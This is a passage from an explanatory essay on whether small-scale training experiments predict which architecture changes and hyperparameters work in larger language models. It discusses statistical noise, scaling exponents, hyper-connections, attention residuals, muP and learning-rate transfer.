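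Zhao and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A result then needs a p-value (the probability of a difference this large arising by chance) below about 0.0026, or a z-score of about 3, to be significant. Only two of the gains, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant, along with five of the six losses.

The evidence for HybridNorm is weaker than this suggests. A z-score treats the noise estimate as exact, but three runs give only a rough estimate. HybridNorm had a single run at 1.2B, and a t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in the noise, gives it a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. Zhao and colleagues trained Softpick three times and report a p-value of 0.0053 from such a test, which becomes about 0.10 when multiplied by 19. They also trained QK-Norm three times, and pooling the variation from all three repeated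 configurations gives a steadier noise estimate of about 0.17 points. With that estimate, the corrected p-value is about 0.01 for Softpick and about 0.25 for HybridNorm. Softpick is therefore probably a real improvement at 1.2B, while HybridNorm is unproven even at that size.

The noise floor may be too low. Zhao and colleagues write in one place that each seed changed the order of the training data and in another that the order stayed the same. If it stayed the same, they left out one of the two sources of variation that Heineman and colleagues measured. Averaging over 12 benchmarks also hides large changes on individual benchmarks. When they retrained the baseline on different hardware, its average changed by only 0.01 points, but its score rose by 2.9 points on a reading benchmark and fell by 2.1 on a common-sense benchmark.

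The correction guards against false positives but can miss real, modest gains. If none of the 19 changes had any effect, about 0.5 of them would be expected to show a nominally significant gain by chance. Zhao and colleagues found six. Several of these are probably real, unless all three baseline runs happened to score low, but the data are not enough to identify which. Reliably detecting a true gain of 0.3 points after the correction would take roughly 15 seeds each for the baseline and the new method. "Most modifications do not transfer" therefore covers both changes that clearly did harm and changes whose benefit was too small for this experiment to detect.

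### The same changes at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained 13 configurations at 3B with the same recipe and the same 23 billion training tokens. These were the baseline, eight changes that had scored above it at 1.2B, and four that had scored well below it. Ten runs finished and three diverged, meaning their loss stopped being a finite number.

All seven gains that finished were still gains, and both losses that finished were still losses, so the sign carried over in all nine cases. The ranking of the gains did not carry over, with the combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU rising from sixth of the seven to first and Softpick falling from first to sixth. Zhao and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.27 between the two orders, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Recalculating it from their published scores gives −0.43. Neither value is statistically significant,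 which with seven items would require a correlation beyond about ±0.79.

These results don't quite establish that small models can identify which changes help but not which help most. QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm, ReLU² and Selective Attention all finished within 0.08 points of one another at 1.2B, far less than the noise, so their order was not a meaningful ranking that could transfer to 3B. The best candidate for a real reversal is Softpick against QK-Norm plus GeGLU. Softpick was ahead by 0.59 points at 1.2B and behind by 0.74 at 3B. If the noise at 3B is similar, this 1.3-point swing is about three standard deviations, but it is also the most extreme of the 21 possible pairs.

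The agreement in sign in all nine cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the 3B results rest on one seed, and every comparison uses the same single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven changes would look good at once. The average gain more than doubled, from 0.5 points at 1.2B to 1.2 at 3B, which could mean that the benefits grow with size or that the baseline was unlucky. Bad luck probably can't explain all of the improvement, because even the smallest gain at 3B was 0.93 points, more than four times the standard deviation at 1.2B. However, nobody has measured the noise at 3B. Three of the seven changes also include QK-Norm, so they are not seven independent confirmations.

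A company that applied the Bonferroni rule at the 1.2B rung of a scaling ladder would have promoted only Softpick and HybridNorm. At 3B, Softpick finished sixth of seven and HybridNorm did not train. The change that did best at 3B had a z-score of 1.60 at 1.2B, below even the uncorrected threshold. A strict test makes sense for a published claim, because readers may build on it. A looser test makes more sense on the lower rungs of a ladder, where a false positive adds only one more run but a false negative can permanently eliminate a good idea.

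### The change that passed at 1.2B and diverged at 3B

HybridNorm looks like the clearest failure of transfer in the study. Zhao and colleagues trained it at 3B parameters with all three seeds, and each run diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, soon after the learning rate peaked. An unlucky seed is an unlikely explanation for three failures in such a narrow window. Zhao and colleagues blame the normalization layer after the feed-forward step, an arrangement that makes very deep transformers unstable. Their 1.2B model has 24 layers and their 3B model has 28.

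However, Zhao and colleagues tested a variant of the method that uses an ordinary normalization layer before attention. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance and Peking University, instead normalizes the query, key and value vectors inside the attention step. (The query and key determine how much one token attends to another, and the value is the information passed along.) Zhuo and colleagues argue that this helps to stabilize training by keeping any one set of weights from inflating the updates to the others. They also tested the variant, under the name Pre-Post. It beat the standard design at 550 million parameters but did worse than the full method.

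Depth also can't be the whole explanation, at least for full HybridNorm. Zhuo and colleagues trained it with 29 layers and 543 million parameters, and it converged, whereas a model with normalization after every step did not. Their largest dense model had about 1.27 billion parameters, so there is still no evidence that full HybridNorm trains well at 3B. The divergence shows that a short test at 1.2B can miss an instability, but not that HybridNorm fails at scale.

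Hyper-connections have also proved unstable in larger models. They replace the single stream that carries information from layer to layer with several parallel streams that mix. Zhao and colleagues tested a reduced version with two streams, because their shared code could not accommodate the full mixing, and training diverged at 3B after 18,300 steps. At DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025, *mHC*) trained the full version at 27B and also found it unstable, with a sudden jump in loss around step 12,000. They traced the problem to the learned mixing weights, which could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times across many layers. They kept the signals under control by forcing each layer's mixing weights to be non-negative, with every row and column adding up to one. So researchers may be able to repair a change that destabilizes a larger model rather than abandon it.

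### What a fixed recipe leaves out

Zhao and colleagues did not tune each method individually, arguing that doing so would bring back unequal effort. They also point out that QK-Norm and Softpick improved the model under the shared recipe, so a change can succeed without individual tuning.

But a shared recipe favors the standard transformer, because settings such as the learning rate and initialization come from years of work on it and haven't been tuned for the new designs. This is the opposite of the bias in the LSTM case, where inventors had tuned their new designs and compared them with a poorly tuned baseline. Original papers therefore tend to overstate gains, while re-tests with a fixed recipe tend to understate them, and the true number of useful changes probably lies between the two counts.

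In Zhuo and colleagues' own experiments, the method of setting the starting weights changed which design did better. They trained the standard design and HybridNorm at 550 million parameters. With one common scheme for setting the weights, the standard design had a perplexity of 20.29 and HybridNorm 20.44. With another, the standard design had 20.44 and HybridNorm 20.00. They gave each design the scheme that suited it best, which left HybridNorm ahead by 0.29. A re-test that used only the first scheme would have shown HybridNorm doing slightly worse, and one that used only the second would have overstated its advantage. Chance may account for some of these small differences, but they are about as large as many published gains.

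This may have hurt some of the losing methods in the Tencent study. LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's output by learned factors that start out tiny, lost 0.9 points at 1.2B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its layers may have learned too slowly under a recipe designed for ordinary layers. LayerScale's inventors had adjusted other settings alongside it.

Tuning the baseline and all 19 changes at 1.2B parameters would take 5,120 runs and about 650,000 accelerator-hours if each got the 256 configurations that Lourie and colleagues used per size. Running one configuration of each takes about 2,600 accelerator-hours. The full search at 34M parameters would take about a thousandth of the compute, but it is only useful if a fair ranking at 34M still holds at 1.2B. Neither re-testing study can show whether it does, because neither tuned its methods at any size.

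### How far 3B is from the frontier

Zhao and colleagues' larger test was still far from frontier scale. They trained the 1.2B and 3B models on the same text, so the larger run used only about 2.5 times as much compute. It took roughly 4×10²⁰ FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 1.2 million times as much. Companies also train larger models on more text, whereas here the number of tokens per parameter fell from about 19 to about 8. Some of the differences between the two models may be due to the larger one having less text per parameter.

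The selection of changes also limits the conclusions. Zhao and colleagues chose changes that cover different parts of the transformer and required each to have at least one published result at 500 million parameters or more. They say the set is neither complete nor random. So 2 in 19 is not an estimate of how often published ideas work, let alone a company's unpublished ones.

The way Zhao and colleagues chose changes for the 3B test also made it nearly impossible to find one that loses slightly at 1.2B but helps in a much larger model. They retrained most of the changes that had done well at 1.2B, but the only losing changes whose 3B runs finished were two that had been 6 and 16 points behind. They did not retrain LayerScale, or two others that had been about half a point or less behind. They acknowledge that some changes that failed in their tests may help at sizes they did not reach, and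 the inventors of at least one of these report gains in a much larger model.

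## Methods whose benefit changes with model size

A method that helps large models much more than small ones is easy to underrate when tested on small models. Josephson thinks such methods account for nearly all past progress, while Greenblatt thinks researchers can still find them with small runs. Both could be right, because if a benefit grows steadily with size, researchers can measure the trend in small runs.

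### How much of past progress shows up in small models

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and used a target loss of 5.3.

No single change gave as much as 2×. Placing the normalization layers before each block's computation instead of after it gave 1.87×. The AdamW optimizer gave 1.67× over stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler method. Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, gave 1.44× over the original transformer's encoding, and the SwiGLU activation gave 1.17×. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

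Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, predicts a total of 21.7×, but a direct comparison of a complete modern transformer with an LSTM showed a gain of 7.9×. The paper explains the shortfall with an analogy. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because nothing around it fits, so someone who swapped the engines would overestimate how much of the progress came from the modern engine. Ablations that revert one component at a time exaggerate each component's contribution in the same way.

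The total rises to about 76× after including generous estimates from other papers for improvements that the experiments did not test (2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers). This still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### The transformer's growing lead

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some gains were much larger at the scale where companies trained their models. They trained modern transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They also trained a "retro" transformer that reversed four changes researchers had made since 2017. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining loss.

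The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the modern transformer's loss falls faster with compute, its compute advantage over the LSTM grows from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the irreducible level) to 29× at 2.5 above that level, and to an estimated 77× at 2017 compute budgets. On the fitted curves, the advantage is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

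The modern and retro transformers had almost the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. If the small difference in exponents is real, however, the gain would grow by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute and would double over seven orders of magnitude. Whether a gain counts as "scale-invariant" can therefore depend on how far it is extrapolated.

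Whether a method's gain grows with scale also depends on which older method it is compared with. By one calculation, mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever larger budgets would appear to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models show a constant 2× gain and no yearly progress. The growth in the first comparison comes from how badly LSTMs scale, so it doesn't help a researcher choose between two kinds of transformer.

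Algorithmic progress has been much slower for small training runs than the headline estimate suggests. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20× over a decade, while hardware would have improved about 32× in the same period under Moore's law.

### What the 88% figure assumes

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352× gain, and dividing compute better between parameters and data (moving from the "Kaplan" to the "Chinchilla" scaling law) gives another 3.7×. Together these two changes give about 1,309×. All other changes give 2.6×, for a total of 3,360×.

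Because gains multiply, they compare the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm of 1,309 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360, so they say that the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gains. That is a share of the 3,360× total they reconstructed. The same two changes explain about 72% of the original 22,000×, also by logarithm.

The calculation relies heavily on extrapolation. Their largest transformer used roughly 2×10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token, so the extrapolation assumes the curves stay straight over another factor of about 65,000 in compute. Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over that range. When they made the gap between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total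 in every case.

The LSTM's exponent is probably the weakest number in the calculation. Gundlach and colleagues concede that LSTMs might scale better if someone tuned them thoroughly at every size, as many researchers did for transformers over several years. Melis and colleagues had already shown how misleading results from an undertuned LSTM can be. The estimate also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before switching to the Chinchilla rule, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

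Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that the 22,000× figure could be about ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to have more compute. In that case, the true figure would be about 2,200×, which is lower than their own 3,360×, and there would be no shortfall to explain.

Their result supports both sides of the argument over small experiments. Josephson's side can point out that an advance worth 7.9× the compute in small models may have been worth hundreds of times the compute in large ones. The other side can reply that Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference in slope on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, using eight V100s (a GPU from 2017) for three days, and that the transformer was already ahead at that size. A researcher who ran the same experiment in 2017 would have known that the transformer was better and that its lead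 was growing, but not whether the lead would reach 500× or 30,000×. The extrapolation has not been checked directly, since nobody has a reason to train an LSTM with 10²² FLOP.

### When the worse method has the steeper curve

The transformer was an easy case because it outperformed the alternatives even at small scale. A new method is harder to judge if it does worse than existing methods in small models but improves faster as models grow.

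Suppose that at some small compute budget, method B has a reducible loss (the part above the irreducible error) 10% higher than method A's. B has a scaling exponent of 0.12 and A has one of 0.10. If both methods get *x* times more compute, the ratio of B's reducible loss to A's is

1.10 × x^(−0.02)

which equals 1 when x = 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. B is worse at every budget below that and better at every budget above it.

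| Compute, relative to the first test | B's reducible loss compared with A's | Compute-equivalent gain of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% higher | 0.45× |
| 10 | 5% higher | 0.66× |
| 100 | 0.3% higher | 0.97× |
| 1,000 | 4% lower | 1.4× |
| 1,000,000 | 17% lower | 4.5× |

Method B trails in any test up to a hundred times the size of the first. But its deficit has already halved at ten times the size, so a company that looks at the trend could keep B.

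Noise makes the crossing point harder to estimate. Suppose A's reducible loss in the first test is 1.0 and every measured loss is uncertain by 0.005, the variation between seeds that Narang and colleagues found for their baseline. One run of each method at each of the two sizes would give a difference in exponents of about 0.02, give or take 0.005. The researcher could be fairly sure that B is catching up, but an error of one standard deviation in either direction would move the crossing point to 45 or 575 times the first budget. The trend is enough to justify a third, larger test, but not to put B straight into the final run.

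This method only works for differences that change smoothly with model size. If B trails by 10% in both tests, a researcher has no reason to continue, even if B would have pulled ahead beyond some larger size.

Loss curves can also cross during training, even when model size is fixed. The ByteDance paper *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared its method with two rivals, AltUp and ResiDual, in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Both rivals were ahead of the standard model early in training, so a short run would have favored them, but the standard model gradually overtook them. After 500 billion tokens, it had a loss of 2.811, compared with 2.827 for AltUp and 2.825 for ResiDual.

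### Ten architectures at up to five sizes

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google looked for such crossings. They trained ten kinds of architecture in one codebase, at up to five sizes each, with the same text and number of training steps for every model. They describe the range as 15 million to 40 billion parameters, but the largest model in their main results, a mixture-of-experts design called the Switch Transformer, has 29.6 billion. None of the other architectures goes beyond about 3 billion, and some stop far below that.

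The table gives the pretraining loss of the standard transformer and five alternatives. The Evolved Transformer is a design found by automated search. GLU uses a gated activation function, and Mixture of Softmaxes (MoS) combines several output distributions into one. Lightweight convolution replaces attention with an operation on nearby tokens that takes less compute, and Performer approximates attention so that the compute it needs grows more slowly with text length.

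| Size of the standard transformer | Standard | Evolved | GLU | MoS | Lightweight convolution | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16M | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| 60M | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| 223M | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| 738M | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| 2.9B | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.75 | not trained |

The ranking of architectures changes with size. The Evolved Transformer beats the standard transformer only at the smallest size. Lightweight convolution almost matches the standard transformer at 16 million parameters but is far behind at 2.9 billion. When Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each architecture's performance against its compute, the standard transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, compared with 0.49 for GLU, 0.32 for lightweight convolution and 0.25 for Performer. They advise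 against committing an expensive run to a design that drastically changes attention.

But most of these reversals were visible at small sizes. The Evolved Transformer had already lost its lead at 60 million parameters. Lightweight convolution trailed the standard transformer by 0.03 at the smallest size, 0.08 at the next and 0.20 at 223 million. The three smallest sizes were enough to rank both designs below the standard transformer, as they ranked at the largest size. The smallest size alone would have given the wrong ranking for the Evolved Transformer.

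The two exceptions come from the largest models. GLU led at the first four sizes but only tied at 2.9 billion parameters. Gated activations have since become standard in much larger models, so the tie seems more likely to reflect something about that run, such as its settings, than a loss of benefit at scale. The Switch Transformer had a higher loss at 29.6 billion parameters (1.62) than at the next size down (1.56). Tay and colleagues warn readers not to trust that point because they had enlarged the model in a "pretty sub-optimal way", and Josephson's team later counted mixture-of-experts, the technique Switch uses, among the largest advances. A single large run with the wrong settings can therefore also produce a false negative, and it costs much more than a small run.

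The setup limits what we can conclude from the slopes. Every model saw the same amount of text, so the larger ones had far less text per parameter, whereas a company would increase the amount of text along with model size. At the largest size, MoS also used 75% more operations per pass than the standard transformer, which may explain its lead.

### Hyper-connections

Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may hurt small models but help large ones, though they give no example. Examples would be hard to find even if they were common, because few people will pay for a large run of a method that failed in a small one. Canon layers come close to being an example, but they did no harm in the smaller models, where their benefit was just hard to detect.

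Zhao and colleagues tested two methods whose benefit may change with model size. At 1.2 billion parameters, hyper-connections lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points and attention residuals lowered it by 6.1, although other researchers had reported that both methods improve models. They suggest that the benefit of hyper-connections may depend on scale, because the original paper on the method reported gains on a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They also state that DeepSeek-V3, a model of that size, used hyper-connections.

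The original paper contains no such result. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 1.2 and 6.9 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters that uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. The claim about DeepSeek-V3 also looks wrong. DeepSeek's researchers later found hyper-connections unstable at 27 billion parameters and had to repair them, so the company probably had not already trained a model 25 times larger with the unrepaired version.

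Zhu and colleagues found gains at the size where Zhao and colleagues found harm. In an ordinary transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, hyper-connections with four streams lowered the loss from 2.811 to 2.781 and raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.8%. At 6.9 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.581 to 2.559 and accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.0%. The method helped at both sizes, and these results don't suggest that it needs a huge model to work. The smaller model had 16 layers, fewer than the 24 in the model Zhao and colleagues used, so a lack of depth doesn't explain the harm they found either.

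A more likely reason is that the two groups tested different methods. Full hyper-connections learn how to mix their parallel streams both before and after each layer. Zhao and colleagues' reduced version does no mixing before each layer, and its second stream only holds a slow-moving average of the layers' outputs. When Zhu and colleagues froze the weights that mix the streams, about 70% of their method's improvement in loss disappeared.

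That can't be the full explanation, because the frozen version still did slightly better than the standard model. The groups also trained on very different numbers of tokens, 23 billion and 500 billion. Zhu and colleagues rescaled some of the starting weights to suit the extra streams, while Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same recipe. Nobody has separated these causes, but none of them is model size.

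Hyper-connections became unstable at larger scale, in DeepSeek's 27B model. Zhu and colleagues had seen no loss spikes in any of their runs with the method, and reported that at 6.9 billion parameters it trained more smoothly than the standard design. According to *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), developers have since adopted the method in frontier language models, mainly in DeepSeek's repaired form. *xHC* (2026) rates that form as the strongest of the family. The small runs correctly showed that the method helps, but they didn't reveal the instability that had to be repaired.

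### Attention residuals

Attention residuals, which the Kimi team at Moonshot AI introduced in March 2026, are a better candidate for a benefit that depends on size, because they address a problem that worsens as models get deeper. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers read. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that every output has equal weight, so the total grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks.

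The Kimi team replaced the plain sum with a weighted one. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer *l* as

a_l = Σ α_{l,i} v_i, with α_{l,i} = softmax over i of (q_l · RMSNorm(v_i))

Here v_i is the output of an earlier layer (or the initial word embedding), and q_l is a vector that layer *l* learns for scoring the earlier outputs. Each layer can therefore draw mostly on the most useful earlier layers. Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so a version that uses less memory adds up the outputs within each block of layers and scores the block totals instead.

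Zhao and colleagues say they checked their code against the original paper line by line. But their published formula divides each score by the square root of the model's width, unlike the versions in *Depth Memory*, *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026). Their 1.2B model has a width of 2,048, so its scores are about 45 times smaller for the same learned vector. Small scores make the softmax weights nearly equal, so each layer receives something close to a plain average of all the earlier layers' outputs.

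Both versions start with equal or nearly equal weights, because *Delta Attention Residuals* describes the learned vector as starting at zero and Zhao and colleagues start it at small random values. But with the extra division, the vector has to become 45 times as large as it would otherwise for a layer to be equally selective. The optimizer may therefore have needed much longer to move away from averaging. This could explain why the model was worse at everything, with a loss of 2.82 compared with 2.49 for the baseline, but nobody has tested this explanation.

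Their version lost 6.7 points at 3 billion parameters, and the deficit was not shrinking as the model grew. A researcher looking for crossing curves would have had no reason to try it at a larger size. Other developers have still used the method in larger models. Zhao and colleagues note that the Kimi team reported gains on a difficult science benchmark with a large mixture-of-experts model, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses the block version, with eight layers to a block. These developers thought the method worthwhile, but their use of it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison at that size would be.

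Attention residuals would be a false negative if the original version, without the extra division, harmed a 1.2B model but helped a much larger one. Testing for harm at 1.2B with Zhao and colleagues' training recipe would take only about 16 hours on eight accelerators.

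## Carrying hyperparameters and training stability from small models to large ones

Width changes the size of many quantities inside a network, so a learning rate that suits a narrow model can make a wide one diverge. A single division by the square root of the model's width may explain why attention residuals did badly at 1.2 billion parameters. Researchers now have rules for adjusting the learning rate and several other settings to a model's size, and these are probably the clearest success of small experiments. Stability has been harder to carry over. Some recipes that trained well at small sizes have broken down in larger runs, in one case after more than two trillion tokens.

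### Why the best learning rate depends on width

The width *n* of a transformer is the number of values it uses to represent each token. In a hidden layer, each output value (an activation) is a weighted sum of *n* inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Developers normally start the weights at random values with a typical size of about 1/√n. The *n* products then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a size of about √n × 1/√n = 1 at any width.

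The changes made in training don't cancel in this way. The Adam optimizer, on which AdamW builds, moves every weight by roughly the same amount *r*, the learning rate, in whichever direction lowers the loss. That direction depends on the sign of the weight's input, so the changes line up with the inputs. If the inputs are of size 1 or so, one step changes the activation by

Δy = Δw₁x₁ + Δw₂x₂ + … + Δwₙxₙ ≈ r × n

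Doubling the width doubles the effect of the same learning rate, so *r* has to shrink as 1/n to keep the effect constant.

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 1.6×10⁻³. One step then changes an activation by up to 0.4. At width 4,096, the same learning rate would change it by up to 6.6, several times the size of the activation, and training would probably diverge. The larger model is 16 times wider, so its learning rate should be 16 times smaller, or 1×10⁻⁴, which brings the maximum change back to 0.4.

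If the learning rate were 16 times smaller for the whole model, the word embeddings would barely learn. Each token selects one row of the embedding table, so there is no sum over *n*, and a step changes each activation by about *r* at any width. Ordinary training uses one learning rate for all the weights, so the best value for a wide model is a compromise between layers that change too fast and layers that change too slowly.

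Maximal update parametrization gives each kind of weight its own rule. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, worked out the rules for Adam:

| Weights | Starting variance, ordinary | Starting variance, muP | Learning rate, ordinary | Learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (word embeddings) and biases | Same at any width | Same at any width | Same at any width | Same at any width |
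| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | Same at any width | Proportional to 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | Same at any width | Proportional to 1/n |

The output weights start smaller than usual because training pushes the last layer's activations in the direction of those weights. The *n* products in the output sum then add up instead of partly cancelling, so with ordinary starting weights of about 1/√n the total would grow as √n. Attention needs a similar correction. An ordinary transformer divides the dot product of a query and a key of length *d* by √d, which is right if the two are unrelated. Training makes them related, so their dot product grows as *d*, and muP divides by *d* instead.

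### Tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a 40-million-parameter one

With these rules, a researcher can tune a narrow copy of the model, called the proxy, and use the best settings for the large model without tuning it. Yang and colleagues first tried this on translation, with a 4-million-parameter proxy and a 40-million-parameter target. For the same compute, they could try 64 settings on the proxy or five on the target, and the proxy search gave slightly better translations in the median case. When they copied the proxy's settings without muP, training diverged. They also tuned a 13-million-parameter proxy for BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The resulting settings beat the published ones for the 350-million-parameter version, which again diverged when they copied settings without muP.

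Their largest test was on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They shrank the width from 4,096 to 256 to make a proxy of about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller than the target. A random search on the proxy used 7% as much compute as pretraining the target once. The resulting model beat OpenAI's published 6.7B model on most benchmarks and roughly matched the published 13B one. Its loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a 6.7B model they trained with OpenAI's original settings.

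Yang and colleagues point out two flaws in the comparison. They had meant to give both models the same position encoding, but the re-trained baseline used a different one by mistake. The muP model also kept diverging because of numerical errors, so they switched it to 32-bit arithmetic, while the baseline used 16-bit. Either difference may account for some of the gain. The divergence is also a small example of the learning rate transferring well when training stability did not.

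Nobody searched for the best settings directly at 6.7 billion parameters, because that would have cost far too much. The experiment therefore shows that the proxy's settings were better than the ones OpenAI's researchers had chosen, but not how close the proxy's settings were to the best.

The proxy has to be large enough for its settings to carry over. Yang and colleagues found that a width of at least 256, four layers and 5,000 training steps was usually enough. They excluded dropout and weight decay, which control how closely a model fits its training data, because the best amount of each depends on the amount of data as well as the model.

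They were also puzzled that the method works at all. A narrow model has to resemble a wide one closely enough to share its best learning rate, but if the two were alike in every respect, nobody would need to train the wide one. The best settings apparently stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. They had no theoretical explanation for this and left open where else it might hold.

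### Depth, batch size and training length

Besides making models wider, companies add layers and train for longer with bigger batches. Each of these changes also shifts the best learning rate.

With *L* layers, a depth correction multiplies what each layer adds to the residual stream by a factor that shrinks with *L*:

h_{l+1} = h_l + L^(−α) × F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the residual stream at layer *l*, and F_l is the layer's computation. If the outputs were unrelated, their sum would grow as √L and α = 0.5 would be enough. If training makes them point the same way, the sum grows as *L* and α has to be 1. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared the two values with ordinary scaling and plain muP in models of 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with α = 1, a scheme they named CompleteP. Earlier theoretical work had considered this impossible.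 At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP models reached the same loss as muP models with 12% less compute when each had its best shape, and with 34% less when they had 179 layers.

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues' *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) disagrees with Dey and colleagues about α. In their experiments at Apple, the best learning rate carried over across depth with either value, and 0.5 gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. They noticed that Dey and colleagues' published code used one value of Adam's ε (a small constant that prevents division by zero) for all weights, although the paper recommends different values. Dey and colleagues have since corrected mistakes in both the code and the paper's rules for ε. If that error caused the disagreement, the setting of ε changed a conclusion about which rule transfers.

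There is a simple argument for how the learning rate *r* should change with batch size and training length. The text in each batch is a random sample, so every step contains a random error proportional to *r*. Over *k* steps these errors add up like a random walk, to about r√k. To keep that total constant, *r* should fall as 1/√k, so a run with four times as many steps needs half the learning rate. If the batch is four times as large and the amount of text stays the same, there are a quarter as many steps, so the learning rate should double.

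Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested both rules with three seeds per setting, and the predicted learning rates almost exactly matched the best ones they measured. Without the correction, the best learning rate did not carry over. Yang and colleagues had reported that it did carry over across training length and batch size, but in much smaller tests. If the 4,096-wide model above also trains for 16 times as many steps as its proxy, its learning rate should fall from 1×10⁻⁴ to 2.5×10⁻⁵. If its batch also grows 16-fold and the number of steps stays the same, the rate should stay at 1×10⁻⁴.

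An agent that tunes in five-minute runs should divide its best learning rate by about eight to train the same model for five hours on the same GPU, with 60 times as many steps. It also can't assume that a short run looks like the beginning of a long one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried 4,842 schedules for lowering the learning rate during training, for five run lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one.

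Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used the rules to transfer much more detailed settings. They split the model into 13 types of component, each with its own learning rate, starting scale and other settings, and tuned all of them in a model with 50 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens. At that size, the best single set of values for the whole model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. They then copied the detailed settings to a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, a run with 420 times the compute, where the speed-up shrank to about 1.3×. They don't know whether the rules are imperfect or whether large models gain less from detailed tuning. They also tested only one dataset and one shape of learning-rate schedule.

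### Fitting formulas to the best settings

Other researchers skip the theory. They measure the best settings at several small sizes, fit a formula to them and extrapolate, as DeepSeek did for its first large language model. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's formula makes the best batch size proportional to C^0.327, where C is training compute, so a run with a thousand times the compute should use a batch about ten times larger.

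A formula that predicts the best batch size from compute is only safe if future runs vary in the same way as the test runs did. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, found that the best batch size depends on the number of training tokens and hardly at all on model size. It looks like a function of compute only if every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, because then tokens and compute rise together. A company that changed that ratio, for example by training a small model on far more text to make it cheaper to run, would get the wrong batch size from the formula.

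Bergsma and colleagues combined the two approaches, using muP for the learning rate and a fitted formula for weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Decay gradually erases old updates, so it controls how much of the training run still affects the final weights. They measure this share as

τ = B / (r × λ × D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, λ is the strength of the decay and D is the number of training tokens. In hundreds of runs, the best τ fell roughly as the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, so a model with four times as much text per parameter should keep about half as large a share. A developer can then solve for λ before starting the large run. The formula still held in a 3.3-billion-parameter model that took about a thousand times more compute than their 111-million-parameter runs. But tuning the decay usually lowered the loss by only a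 few thousandths, so the test would not have detected a modest error in the formula.

A theoretical rule for setting hyperparameters needs no large runs to calibrate it, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions about how training behaves. A fitted formula assumes less about why the best settings change with scale, but it needs many well-tuned runs, and a trend measured up to 3 billion parameters may not continue to 300 billion.

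### Does muP deserve the credit?

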